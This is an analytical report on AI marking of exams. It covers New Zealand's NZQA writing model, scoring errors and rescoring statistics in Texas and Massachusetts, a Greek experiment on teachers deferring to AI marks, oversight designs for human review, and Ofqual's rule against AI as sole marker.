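ClearPoint examined the in-house system in September and October 2025, when it was still a prototype. The company thought the scoring worked well, but found that NZQA had not defined what results would make the model acceptable for live use. It also found no system for detecting a decline in performance and no written procedure for returning to an earlier version if an update went wrong. The lack of acceptance criteria was especially serious because an organisation that sets no standard in advance can easily decide afterwards that any result is acceptable.

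The review also found that NZQA had no direct access to the answers students finally submitted. It reconstructed them from snapshots that the exam platform had saved at intervals of 30 seconds to five minutes, and nothing showed definitively which snapshot was final. Human markers faced the same uncertainty. Comparing their marks with the model's can't reveal this problem, because both could give the same mark to an unfinished draft.

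ClearPoint returned in mid-2026, when the model had been live for one round. Its *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) counts seven of its nine original recommendations as addressed. NZQA had added acceptance criteria to its requirements in January, before live use, though ClearPoint doesn't give the thresholds. NZQA had also documented how to monitor performance and when to keep the previous model. ClearPoint relied on NZQA's documents and interviews and did not test the accuracy of the marks.

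Two recommendations were still in progress. Instructions for diagnosing and repairing faults were incomplete, and NZQA had not yet decided how large a difference between groups of students would be a cause for concern or who would have to act on it. Staff still had to download students' responses by hand and clean them up. ClearPoint counted this problem as addressed because NZQA had done what it could, but again urged NZQA to get the responses from the supplier in a form that needed no reassembly.

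NZQA dropped the part of the prototype that used a language model to explain the scores. ClearPoint had found no evidence that these explanations were reliable, and NZQA decided that individual students did not need them. A plausible but false explanation would have been worse than none. However, the system also cannot run an earlier version of the scoring model once a newer one has replaced it. Schools can ask NZQA to check a result, and a person can mark the script again, but NZQA may be unable to reproduce the original score or explain why the model gave it.

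### Whether to keep the borderline marking blind

Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could mark fewer scripts near the cut score, or replace blind marking of this group with a human review of the model's scores. This could save a lot of human marking, since these 10,000 scripts make up about 60% of it. They base the suggestion on the high agreement between the model and human markers. But their tables give figures only for all the marked scripts combined, not for this group, and they don't report how often a human mark changed a student's result.

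NZQA could work this out from marks it already has by counting, for each distance from the cut score, how often the blind human mark changed a pass to a fail or the reverse. If people changed 30% of results within one point of the cut score but only 1% at four points, there would be a good case for no longer having people mark the more distant scripts. Markers would still mark the remaining scripts independently.

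Showing markers the model's score is riskier. It could save time on every script, but markers may anchor on the score. Agreement between markers and the model could then rise for that reason alone, which would make the agreement figures much less useful. NZQA also uses human marks to retrain the model, and after September 2025 it selected 5,899 of the shorter pieces and 6,088 of the longer ones for this purpose. If the model's scores had influenced those marks, the model would be trained partly on its own output, and its tendency to mark accuracy too low could become harder to correct.

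NZQA could test for anchoring by showing markers the model's scores for a random half of the borderline scripts and hiding them for the other half. If markers changed far fewer results when they saw the scores, anchoring would be the likely reason. NZQA could also exclude the scripts marked with visible scores from the training data.

### Teachers' objections and other exams

In September 2026, a teachers' union warned of the risks of AI marking and argued that AI should assist teachers without replacing them (Otago Daily Times, *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*). NZQA had answered a similar concern a year earlier. In *Embracing AI in student assessments*, Klinkum (2025) promised that AI would act as "a member of the team" and would not replace NZQA's assessment specialists, and wrote that cutting costs was not the aim in the foreseeable future.

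This reply is convincing about the specialists who set the standard, but less so about markers. Roughly 70% of scripts now have no human reader. In a March 2025 email, Klinkum acknowledged that NZQA would spend less on markers, though the cost of connecting the software to its other systems would cancel out the savings for some time. In its July 2025 briefing notes, NZQA pointed out that many markers are teachers who learn about students' writing from marking and can use this in their classes. Fewer teachers will have that opportunity if the software does more of the marking, especially if NZQA also has people mark fewer borderline scripts.

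NZQA says that in 2025 automated scoring and other improvements brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks, giving schools more time to help students who had failed. It is unclear how much of this was due to automated scoring.

Official guidance meanwhile told teachers to avoid using AI tools to mark work. NZQA has a reasonable explanation for what may look like hypocrisy. It had tested its models on tens of thousands of New Zealand scripts, whereas a teacher using a general-purpose chatbot usually has much less reason to trust it.

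In 2025, Klinkum announced that NZQA would test AI marking in other subjects, using past answers from selected end-of-year exams, and promised to extend it only where it marked at least as well as people. ClearPoint thinks the technical platform could handle more subjects without much difficulty. Dong and Darr are more cautious about the marking itself. They say that success in the writing test can't show whether the approach would work elsewhere, and that each new subject would need its own training data, validation and fairness checks.

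Writing is relatively well suited to AI marking because the same four elements apply in every round, so old scripts remain useful for training. In a history exam, the questions and the relevant facts change, and a well-written answer may be wrong. The model tends to give similar marks for content and language, so in history it might reward fluent mistakes. In the email, Klinkum described the writing standard as tightly defined and said it was too early to judge how widely AI could mark other exams. To show that a model marks history as well as people do, NZQA would need a benchmark from two people marking the same history scripts blind.

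## When automated scores are wrong: state tests in Texas and Massachusetts

Texas and Massachusetts use software to score essays in their state tests, and schools in both states found wrong scores after receiving the results. Texas school districts have asked for tens of thousands of rescores. In Massachusetts, an elementary school teacher discovered a fault that affected about 1,400 essays.

### How Texas scores written answers

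The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) test pupils from third grade, around age eight, into high school. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that a 2023 redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many questions requiring a written answer. That December, the Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, started using what it calls an automated scoring engine. To build it, the agency gathered 3,000 answers, had people score them in two rounds, and programmed the engine to give the scores a person would have given.

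Unlike generative AI such as ChatGPT, the engine has the single job of reproducing human scores, like the scoring model in New Zealand. Officials instead stress that it does not "learn" from one response to the next, according to Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. That distinguishes them poorly, because the model behind a chatbot doesn't normally change between answers either.

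The engine scores each answer first. People then score at least 25% of the answers, and the Texas Education Agency uses their scores to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period. An answer can go to a person because the engine has low confidence in its score or because the answer is unusual. The San Antonio Report's examples of unusual answers are those that have fewer words than expected, are in another language or repeat too much of the question. A person's score overrides the engine's.

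The Texas Education Agency defends the arrangement in *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a study of the first spring round. On a random sample of answers, the engine met the agency's performance criteria for every question. It did badly on answers it had flagged for low confidence, which the agency reasonably takes as a sign that the answers going to people were the ones that needed human scoring. Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), a guide for Texas schools, describes an earlier test on answers that people had scored in spring 2023. In that test, the engine matched a human score exactly at least as often as a second person did.

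### An argument about zeros

These results did not reassure the districts, many of which had seen a surge in zeros. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde told NBC DFW in 2024 that 45% to 50% of students were getting zero, depending on their grade. The Austin Chronicle's *Can Confidence in the STAAR Test Get Any Lower?* (2024) reports that 36% of essays across the state scored zero, as did 48% of those in fifth grade.

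The agency offered other explanations. Many students in the December 2023 round were retaking a test they had failed, and the agency told the Dallas Observer that a change to the rubric caused the later rise. Both explanations are plausible. In 2016, before the engine was introduced, human scorers also wrongly gave zeros to dozens of essays in the Lewisville district, according to The Texas Tribune (2018).

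The share of zeros can't show whether the engine or the rubric caused them. To find out, people have to score the same answers with the same rubric, as in the agency's studies. But even with good agreement overall, the engine could still have a fault that affected only one kind of answer, and a district that suspected such a fault had little evidence except its own students' essays.

### What happened when districts asked again

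Districts can pay to have a person rescore an answer. Menchaca reports that they made 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The table shows how many scores went up.

| | Submitted | Share raised |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, first batch | Over 4,600 | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | Over 5,400 | 35% |
| Dallas, 2026 | Over 5,100 | 34% |
| Texas, 2025 | About 21,600 | 28% |
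| Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | About 21% |

The first two Dallas figures are the district's, as reported in *How valid and reliable is this?* (2025) and *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, both from ATPE, a Texas teachers' association. The third comes from Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes Menchaca's article in the Tribune. The statewide share for 2025 comes from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The 2026 share is calculated on the assumption that all of the roughly 13,300 corrections that year came from requests. Dallas's first batch was larger than the state's total for spring 2024, so the two figures must cover different periods or count different things.

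Neither the one-third figure nor the much lower one the agency prefers is the engine's error rate. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, and fewer than 0.5% of their written answers had a score changed, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), which reprints the Tribune's article.

Suppose software scores 100,000 essays and gets 4,000 of them wrong, half too low and half too high. Teachers request rescoring for 1,000 essays whose scores look too low, and human scorers raise 350 of them. That is 35% of the rescored essays, almost nine times the true error rate of 4%, because the teachers chose the most suspicious scores. Dividing the 350 corrections by all 100,000 essays gives 0.35%, which is far too low because it misses the 1,650 other scores that were too low, which nobody asked about,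 and the 2,000 that were too high, which nobody complains about.

The next year, teachers submit 3,000 essays, including many that look only slightly too low, and people raise the scores of 600. The rescoring rate falls to 20%, although the software is as accurate as before. Something similar may explain why the statewide rate fell in 2026 as requests tripled, so the lower rate doesn't show that the engine improved.

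Rescoring in Texas can't lower a score, which distorts the figures further. Two competent markers often differ by a point. Suppose a second marker would give one point more on 15% of essays and one point less on another 15%. Then 15% of requests will succeed even if nothing was wrong with the first scores, while the essays that would have lost a point keep their original scores.

The corrections also don't show that the engine is worse than people. Of the scores that went up in 2026, computers had given 58% and people 42%. If people scored about a quarter of all answers, a score from a person was roughly twice as likely to go up as one from the engine. This comparison is unfair to the human markers, who get the answers that are hard for the engine to score, and districts may have been more willing to challenge some kinds of answer than others. But a district that blames the engine for all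 its corrections is probably wrong about a large share of them.

The agency also corrected scores that it said the engine had not assigned. Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that about 27,200 students received extra credit in September 2026 after the agency's annual review of results. That is about twice the number of scores that rose after the spring rescoring. The review covered questions that students answer by typing a number, a word or a phrase, which should be the easiest answers to match to a key.

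### Looking for a pattern in the appeals

Rescoring results are more useful when they differ sharply between groups of answers. In 2025, 85% of the third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring came back with a higher score, compared with about 35% of its submissions overall. ATPE put the statewide third-grade rate at 70% at that point. Teachers of every grade were presumably choosing essays whose scores looked too low, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The engine may have misapplied the rubric on one third-grade question, or the people who trained it may have misread the rubric. Third-grade teachers may also have been more selective.

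The agency could find out fairly cheaply by having people score a random sample of answers to that question and comparing their scores with the engine's. Appeals can help the agency choose which questions to check, but they don't show how common the fault is.

A random sample is also a slow way to find a rare fault. If something goes badly wrong with two essays in every thousand, a sample of 500 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. If it does contain one, a reviewer may mistake it for ordinary disagreement. A teacher can spot the fault without a sample when a child she knows writes well gets a zero.

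### A zero in Lowell

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) didn't fit their essays, and alerted the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-read three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

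According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the state education department sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems before families get the full reports. Lowell complained during that period. The department's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and found that the software had scored roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays incorrectly, or about 0.2%. The problem was resolved in early August.

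The department said the errors affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays across 145 districts is almost ten per district, so the average may be per school.

The department described the cause only as a temporary technical issue. ClassCloud, an education company's newsletter, reported that Crocker-Roberge found the software taking points off students who quoted the passage without quotation marks. This account is secondhand, and the company has something to sell. If the account is right, at least some of the errors came from how the software scored essays, and repairing a temporary malfunction might not have fixed them.

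### Why the 10% check missed it

Massachusetts had tested automated scoring for years. In pilots in 2017 and 2018, software rescored close to 400,000 answers, and its scores agreed well with human scores (Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, 2019). In live use, the software gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and a person then scores 10% of the essays. In grade 10, both the software and a person score every essay (Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*).

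The department hasn't said why the 10% check didn't reveal the problem, but a rough calculation suggests how it could have been missed. If people read a random tenth of the 750,000 essays, they would have read 75,000, including about 140 with faulty scores. If people and software normally disagree by at least a point on 20% of essays, they would disagree on 15,000 of those 75,000. The 140 faulty scores would raise the disagreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, so anyone watching only that rate would have seen nothing unusual.

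By this account, the check caught faulty scores, but nobody connected them. A gap of six points on a seven-point scale is easy to spot if someone looks at individual essays, so the department could have a person investigate every gap of four points or more on the day it appears. The reviewers of New Zealand's writing test recommended something similar for large errors that the software hadn't flagged.

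The fault may also have affected a batch from which the human markers read few essays. A temporary problem could start and end between checks, and a 10% sample would include few essays from any one classroom. The chance that it included none of the three Lowell essays was about 73% (0.9³).

Cognia had the affected essays rescored, and the department says the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches was also reviewed again. Crocker-Roberge thought AI scoring could give schools useful results sooner, but suggested that checking one essay in ten might not be enough for high-stakes reporting. The department's description of its scoring, last updated on 26 September 2025, still lists the share checked as 10% for grades 3 to 8. Checking more essays would make a person more likely to read any given essay with a wrong score. But it would not help much if the department still looked only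 at the overall rate of agreement, because the number of ordinary disagreements would rise in proportion.

### Who can afford to ask

A Texas district pays $50 for each rescore that does not result in "an improved score", and nothing if the score goes up, according to *Reporting Events*, the Texas Education Agency's manual for test coordinators. Dallas would therefore have owed about $168,000 in 2026 for the two-thirds of its requests that failed, or just under $100 for each score that rose. At the statewide success rate, each higher score cost districts nearly $200.

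For Dallas this may have been good value. STAAR results count toward the A to F grades that the state gives schools and districts, and the state can replace a district's elected board if its schools do badly for several years. The Austin Chronicle reported in May 2026 that the agency had taken over four districts since October 2025 because of low scores. Dallas officials estimated that requested and automatic rescores together raised five schools by one letter grade.

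Arlington gained less from its spending on rescores. The district paid more than $200,000 in 2025 and got "slightly improved" results, according to The Dallas Express, citing the television station WFAA. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports 4,370 requests, which at $50 each would come to $218,500, so the reported cost may not account for successful requests. The state also left the rescores out of the district's ratings that August, and Arlington had to appeal.

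In 2026, more than 250 of the state's about 1,200 districts and charter networks asked for rescores. Each needed money and someone with time to read the essays. Districts also have a reason to choose students whose scores could change a school's grade. One large district, North East, reviewed its scores and decided that requests would not help its students' results or its ratings. A child whose wrong score makes no difference to the school may have no one to request a rescore for them, although parents can also do so for a fee.

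The agency now reduces this unfairness by automatically rescoring essays, at no charge, when a student is one point short of the next performance level. This helps students in rich and poor districts alike, and it assigns human markers to the essays where a small error matters most. An essay that deserved six points and got zero is not automatically rescored unless the student is also one point short. One district told the Tribune that it used its own rescoring requests for students who were two points short.

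Jake Kobersky, the agency's spokesperson, says that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. That is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading tests. The agency has given inconsistent figures for the reduction in temporary scorers. In 2024, an official told the Tribune that the number of temporary scorers would fall from about 6,000 to under 2,000. In 2026, a representative told The Austin Chronicle that it had fallen by almost 10,000 from about 15,000, with net savings of $9.8 million.

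Delay also harms students. The Longview News-Journal reports that rescored results arrive weeks after the school year ends, and until then some students believe they have failed and may have to take a remedial class. Scoring everything by hand would spare some of these students the wait, but everyone else would wait longer for their results.

In Massachusetts, one teacher's complaint led the contractor to correct essay scores in 145 districts, most of which had presumably not noticed the errors. In Texas, a rescoring request covers only one test. If the agency raises a score because the scoring engine misread a type of answer, other students who wrote similar answers will benefit only if the agency looks for them.

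## Whether teachers catch a wrong mark: an experiment in Greece

The wrong scores in Lowell came to light because a teacher thought they didn't fit the essays. Many plans for AI marking assume that a person will routinely check the model's marks and correct any that are wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark less fully when they think it came from AI rather than from a colleague.

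### One wrong mark in four situations

The team recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums. Each teacher saw one student's work in a subject area that matched their own, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The work contained five answers, each listed as correct or incorrect, and already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

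A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of four conditions. In two of them, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other two, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. In each pair, half the teachers read that the 5 came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI grading system. Everything else was the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the stated source.

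Teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The main outcome, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between that grade and the fair one:

**Gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|**

A teacher who raised the harsh 5 to a 7 would have a gap of 1, while one who left it at 5 would have a gap of 3.

| The 5 was | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted effect of AI label |
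|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The last column adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, their experience and how generously they marked an earlier exercise. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

With a harsh mark, the AI label widened the gap, lowering the student's mark by an adjusted 0.30 points out of ten, or 22% of the colleague group's average gap. The simple difference between the two groups' averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

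The label made no measurable difference when the mark was generous, but the interval is wide and doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between generous and harsh marks when they analysed all the teachers together.

The researchers registered the study before it began, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. But the public entry, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes only two groups of 300 teachers and a measure of how close their grades are to the first grader's. It doesn't mention the split between harsh and generous marks or the fairness gap. The researchers may have included both in the part of the registration that readers can't see.

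### How much of the error survived

The label's effect was small compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected under either label. If every teacher had kept the 5, the average gap would have been 3. When the mark was too harsh, 46% of that gap remained if it was labelled as a colleague's and 53% if it was labelled as AI's. When the mark was too generous, 64% remained with the colleague label and 60% with the AI label. These teachers had a list that practically gave them the right answer. The averages don't show whether about half the teachers kept the 5 or most moved part of the way towards the right mark.

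The suggested mark may not have caused all of this, because no group graded the work without seeing a 5. Some teachers might have given 7 for four correct answers anyway, or 4 for one correct answer out of kindness. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers wrote that grading should take account of illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. One asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year.

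### Competence and accountability

After grading, teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intent, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to explain the label's effect on harsh marks, attributing about 73% of it to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares were calculated separately and overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. On this account, teachers let a strict AI mark stand when they saw the system as competent and accountable, because harshness can look like expertise. They were more sceptical of a generous AI mark.

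This explanation is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. The calculation multiplies the label's effect on the ability rating by the link between that rating and the gap. If the AI label lowered the ratings, the product can be positive only if teachers who thought less of the grader left larger gaps, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so a teacher who had kept the 5 might have rated the grader more highly to justify the decision. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

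The effect appeared even though the teachers were somewhat negative about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.33. Dolan (2026) puts this contrast in the title, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. As Lee and See pointed out, reliance doesn't always match trust, so a department can't assume that sceptical staff will check marks carefully.

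The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology, at roughly half a mark in each group. Monash University's announcement, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, presents younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. This claim is too strong, because some of the confidence intervals overlap and the differences between groups may be partly due to chance. The headline is also too broad, since the label had no measurable effect on generous marks.

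### What a seven-minute survey cannot show

Half of the teachers finished the survey in about seven minutes or less. They graded one piece of work by a student they didn't know, and their mark had no consequences for the student. A real marker might take more care, or might take less after marking dozens of scripts in an evening. The teachers also had a list of which answers were correct, which is rare in real marking. Without one, teachers might rely more on a suggested mark, or ignore it and form their own view.

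Every teacher saw a wrong mark, so the experiment can't show whether teachers distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. A teacher who rejected every AI suggestion might do very well in this study but wrongly change many accurate marks at work. The teachers also couldn't learn from experience that the system was often too harsh. The error was always three marks and the suggestion always 5, so the results may not apply to a one-mark error at a pass boundary.

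The harm also depends on whether a model tends to mark too harshly or too generously. The University of Cambridge warned that AI "underestimates brilliance" in psychology essays, so teachers who deferred to harsh marks there would mostly hurt the strongest students. But in *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), the AI generally gave more points than the human examiners in the first of two rounds of grading. Deferring to harsh marks would matter less in an exam like that, although the Greek teachers also left many overly generous marks uncorrected.

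Experts don't always defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. They conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to have either a person or AI handle a case alone than to have a person handle it with AI assistance. Radiologists reading scans may have more reason to trust their own judgement than teachers completing a short survey, but the finding shows that reviewers can also err by dismissing good advice.

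The Greek team has registered trials that address some of these gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is designed to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) includes teachers who grade without AI, a comparison the first experiment lacked.

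The researchers are also developing a training programme, and Rigissa Megalokonomou told Monash that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough. But simple warnings have helped in other experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. Unlike in Greece, the type of error made no detectable difference to whether participants followed the AI, but they may not have seen one type as worse than the other.

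### Anchoring without a machine

Anchoring on a suggested mark can occur whoever suggested it, whereas deference to machines is the extra weight a person gives a mark because it came from a machine. The Greek experiment showed the same mark, 5, under both labels, so it measured deference but not anchoring. Removing the words "AI grading system" from the screen might reduce deference, but only hiding the mark removes the anchor.

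Exam researchers found signs of anchoring long before today's chatbots. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro (2007) had experienced examiners re-mark 200 Classical Greek exam scripts, each marked out of 60. Examiners gave exactly the same total as the original on 17% of scripts when they could not see the original marks and comments, and on 50% when they could. The average difference fell from two marks to less than one.

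More agreement isn't necessarily bad, since the original examiner's comments may have pointed to something the second would otherwise have missed. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) compared several ways of handling challenged marks, using 32 examiners and papers from three exam boards. The researchers estimated each script's true score by averaging many blind marks. Examiners who reviewed the original marking usually came closer to that score than those who marked the script blind. The best method had two examiners mark blind and then agree on a result, but it beat ordinary review by only about 5% to 6% of scripts.

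This is good evidence that one blind re-mark is not always the fairest response to an appeal. The comparison should have favoured the single blind marks, because the estimated true score included them. But the trial involved only human markers, and its results may not carry over to a model's marks. An examiner's note usually gives some idea of why an answer lost a mark, whereas Williamson cites warnings that a model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the score. And if a model repeats one mistake across hundreds of scripts, a reviewer who is swayed slightly by each suggested mark will pass on part of that mistake every time.

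### Where to put the person

The most familiar arrangement is to show a person every script with the model's suggested mark. Williamson, writing for Ofqual, sees no efficiency gain in reviewing every response, and lists anchoring and uncritical review as risks. Vidal Rodeiro's examiners also gained no speed from seeing earlier marks. Some had expected to, but they managed five or six scripts an hour either way. Reviewers who go much faster are probably reading less. Williamson still sees some value in full review during development, because people can learn a great deal from the disagreements.

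In blind parallel marking, a person and a model mark the same script separately, and the script goes to another examiner if their marks differ widely. Williamson notes that this avoids anchoring and gives exam boards a useful way to monitor their markers. It saves no marking time, because a person still marks every script. The examiner who settles the differences must also be confident about weighing a human mark against an AI one. If that examiner can see which mark came from the AI, they may still defer to it. Showing the two marks without labels would reduce this risk.

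A version that takes fewer resources has the same person mark first and then look at the AI's result. Their first judgement is independent, but they might still abandon a good mark after seeing a different one, or defend a bad mark out of pride. Recording the original mark would at least show how often people changed their marks after seeing the AI's, and whether the changes were improvements.

Sampled checks save the most time because most scripts keep the model's mark. Williamson points out that this places a heavy burden on the exam board to show that the marks are valid, reliable and unbiased, and that experts haven't agreed on how much evidence is enough. The board must also decide in advance what to do if it finds a bad mark in the sample. Re-marking every script could cancel the time savings, while re-marking only the affected scripts means that people judge some students and software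 judges others.

These arrangements can be combined. New Zealand, for example, has people mark writing scripts near the cut score without seeing the model's scores, though its reviewers have suggested showing them those scores instead. Williamson wants exam boards to state who is accountable for the final mark, whichever arrangement they choose.

### AI as a third eye

Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, tried the human-first arrangement at the University of Newcastle in Australia. Student teachers there must submit a portfolio of lesson plans, pupils' work and reflections before they qualify. The researchers built a tool on GPT-4, which they described as a "third eye" for moderation. It matched passages in a portfolio to the rubric, quoted them as evidence, drafted feedback and suggested scores.

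Six assessors took part in a three-and-a-half-hour workshop. They first assessed a literacy-teaching portfolio without AI, then a mathematics-teaching portfolio with the tool. The instructions for the second task were to form a judgement before looking at the tool's output, check its claims against the portfolio and make the final decision themselves.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 78.8 minutes | About 13 minutes |
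| Standards covered, out of 7 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Feedback that cited evidence | 33% | 78% |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 90 | 45 |

In 52% of the judgements the researchers compared, the AI and the assessors identified similar strengths and weaknesses. In another 26%, they reached a similar overall view but emphasised different evidence. They reached different conclusions in 15%, and in the other 7% the AI raised evidence the assessors had not mentioned. Disagreements were more common where a judgement depended on context or implicit evidence. Assessors said these disagreements made them return to the portfolio and explain their reasoning, and that the tool helped reveal marking that was too severe or too generous.

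The time saved is the least convincing result. All six assessors used the AI second, on a different portfolio, after practising on the first. One portfolio may have been easier. Assessors at the university normally spend three to four hours on a submission, so it is hard to see how they could read a portfolio, form an independent judgement, check the AI's evidence and edit the feedback in 13 minutes. Some probably relied on the passages the tool selected. The assessors noted that fluent drafts could hide weak evidence, and that they needed to slow down at borderline decisions.

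Ersozlu and colleagues call the study a pilot and don't claim that AI caused the differences. They had no independent measure of whether the final judgements were right. Better-organised feedback could accompany a worse mark, and agreement with the AI could come from anchoring. To test whether the AI improves marking, researchers could record each assessor's mark before and after the AI's output appears, then ask a panel that has seen neither mark to assess the same portfolio. If the changes usually brought assessors' marks closer to the panel's, the AI would be helping.

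### What 50 hours of checking can buy

Suppose a model marks 1,000 scripts and gets 100 of them seriously wrong. A person who marks a script from scratch takes ten minutes and is also wrong on one in ten, independently of the model. A quick review of a suggested mark takes three minutes and catches half of the model's errors. The Greek results make that catch rate plausible but don't establish it. In blind parallel marking, a senior examiner spends 12 minutes on each script where the two marks differ and always gets it right. If both marks are wrong, assume they match and nobody notices the error.

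| Arrangement | Human time | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|
| A person marks everything, with no AI | 167 hours | 100 |
| A person quickly reviews every suggested mark | 50 hours | 50 |
| Blind parallel marking of every script | 203 hours | 10 |
| Blind parallel marking of 240 random scripts only | 49 hours | 78 |

Full parallel marking catches 90 of the model's 100 errors but takes longer than having people mark without AI. The senior examiner spends the extra 36 hours settling 180 disagreements, half of them caused by human mistakes. An exam board would therefore choose this design for accuracy. It will work less well if people and models tend to mark the same scripts wrongly. With 30 shared errors instead of ten, for example, 30 wrong marks would remain.

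With only 50 hours available, quick review leaves fewer wrong marks than blind-marking a sample if reviewers catch more than about 22 of the 100 errors. But if hurried reviewers also wrongly changed 3% of the model's 900 correct marks, they would add 27 errors, and the advantage over the sample would disappear. Blind-marking a sample also lets the department estimate the model's error rate. A log of reviewers' corrections can't be used for this, since it contains only the errors they noticed. Similarly, the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that teaching assistants agreed with 88% of an AI tool's rubric judgements and corrected the other 12%, but these figures don't show how many of the accepted judgements were wrong.

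A department can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong marks by adapting a method that exam boards already use. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes "seed scripts", which senior examiners mark in advance and the board then mixes into each marker's work without identifying them. To test reviewers of AI marks, the department could attach a deliberately wrong suggested mark to each of 50 such scripts, half too harsh and half too generous. If reviewers corrected 25 of the 50, their true detection rate would probably be between 36% and 64%. Reviewing the 50 scripts would take two and a half hours, and the department would have to restore the correct marks before releasing any results.

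## Rules that require a human judge: exams and universities in England

A department that has measured how often its reviewers catch wrong marks can decide for itself whether that rate is good enough. England's exam boards have less freedom because Ofqual does not allow them to use AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark. This rule doesn't cover university degrees, but the law protects universities from some complaints about marks because an expert has judged the work. A university that lets AI do the judging may lose that protection.

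### What Ofqual forbids and what it encourages

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that issue regulated qualifications) to say that using AI as a sole marker broke its rules. In a policy paper the following April, it explained that this was partly because the rules require human judgement in marking decisions (Ofqual, 2024). The rules define an assessor as a "person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications.

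The rest of Ofqual's reasoning is precautionary. It thought that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how AI reaches a mark could make results unfair. About 240 organisations issue some 11 million certificates a year under its rules, and employers and universities rely on these certificates, so Ofqual wanted to keep untested technology out of the highest-stakes decisions.

A good enough record of accuracy and fairness could remove one of these reasons, the need for precaution, but not the other, which is that software is not a person. Ofqual would still have to change its rules or decide that some form of human oversight satisfies them. The policy paper leaves room for this, since it says that Ofqual may add, remove or amend rules and describes what is missing as further information and evidence.

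The ban also doesn't cover all marking by computer. Ofqual doesn't count software as AI if it only applies a marking grid fixed by human experts, so a computer can still mark multiple-choice answers. AI may also contribute to marking. In the January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, Williamson welcomes its use in training markers and in quality assurance. In blind parallel marking, for example, a large disagreement between the model and the examiner could be referred to a second examiner or lead to more training for the first. If the model is wrong, it usually just takes up some of the second examiner's time.

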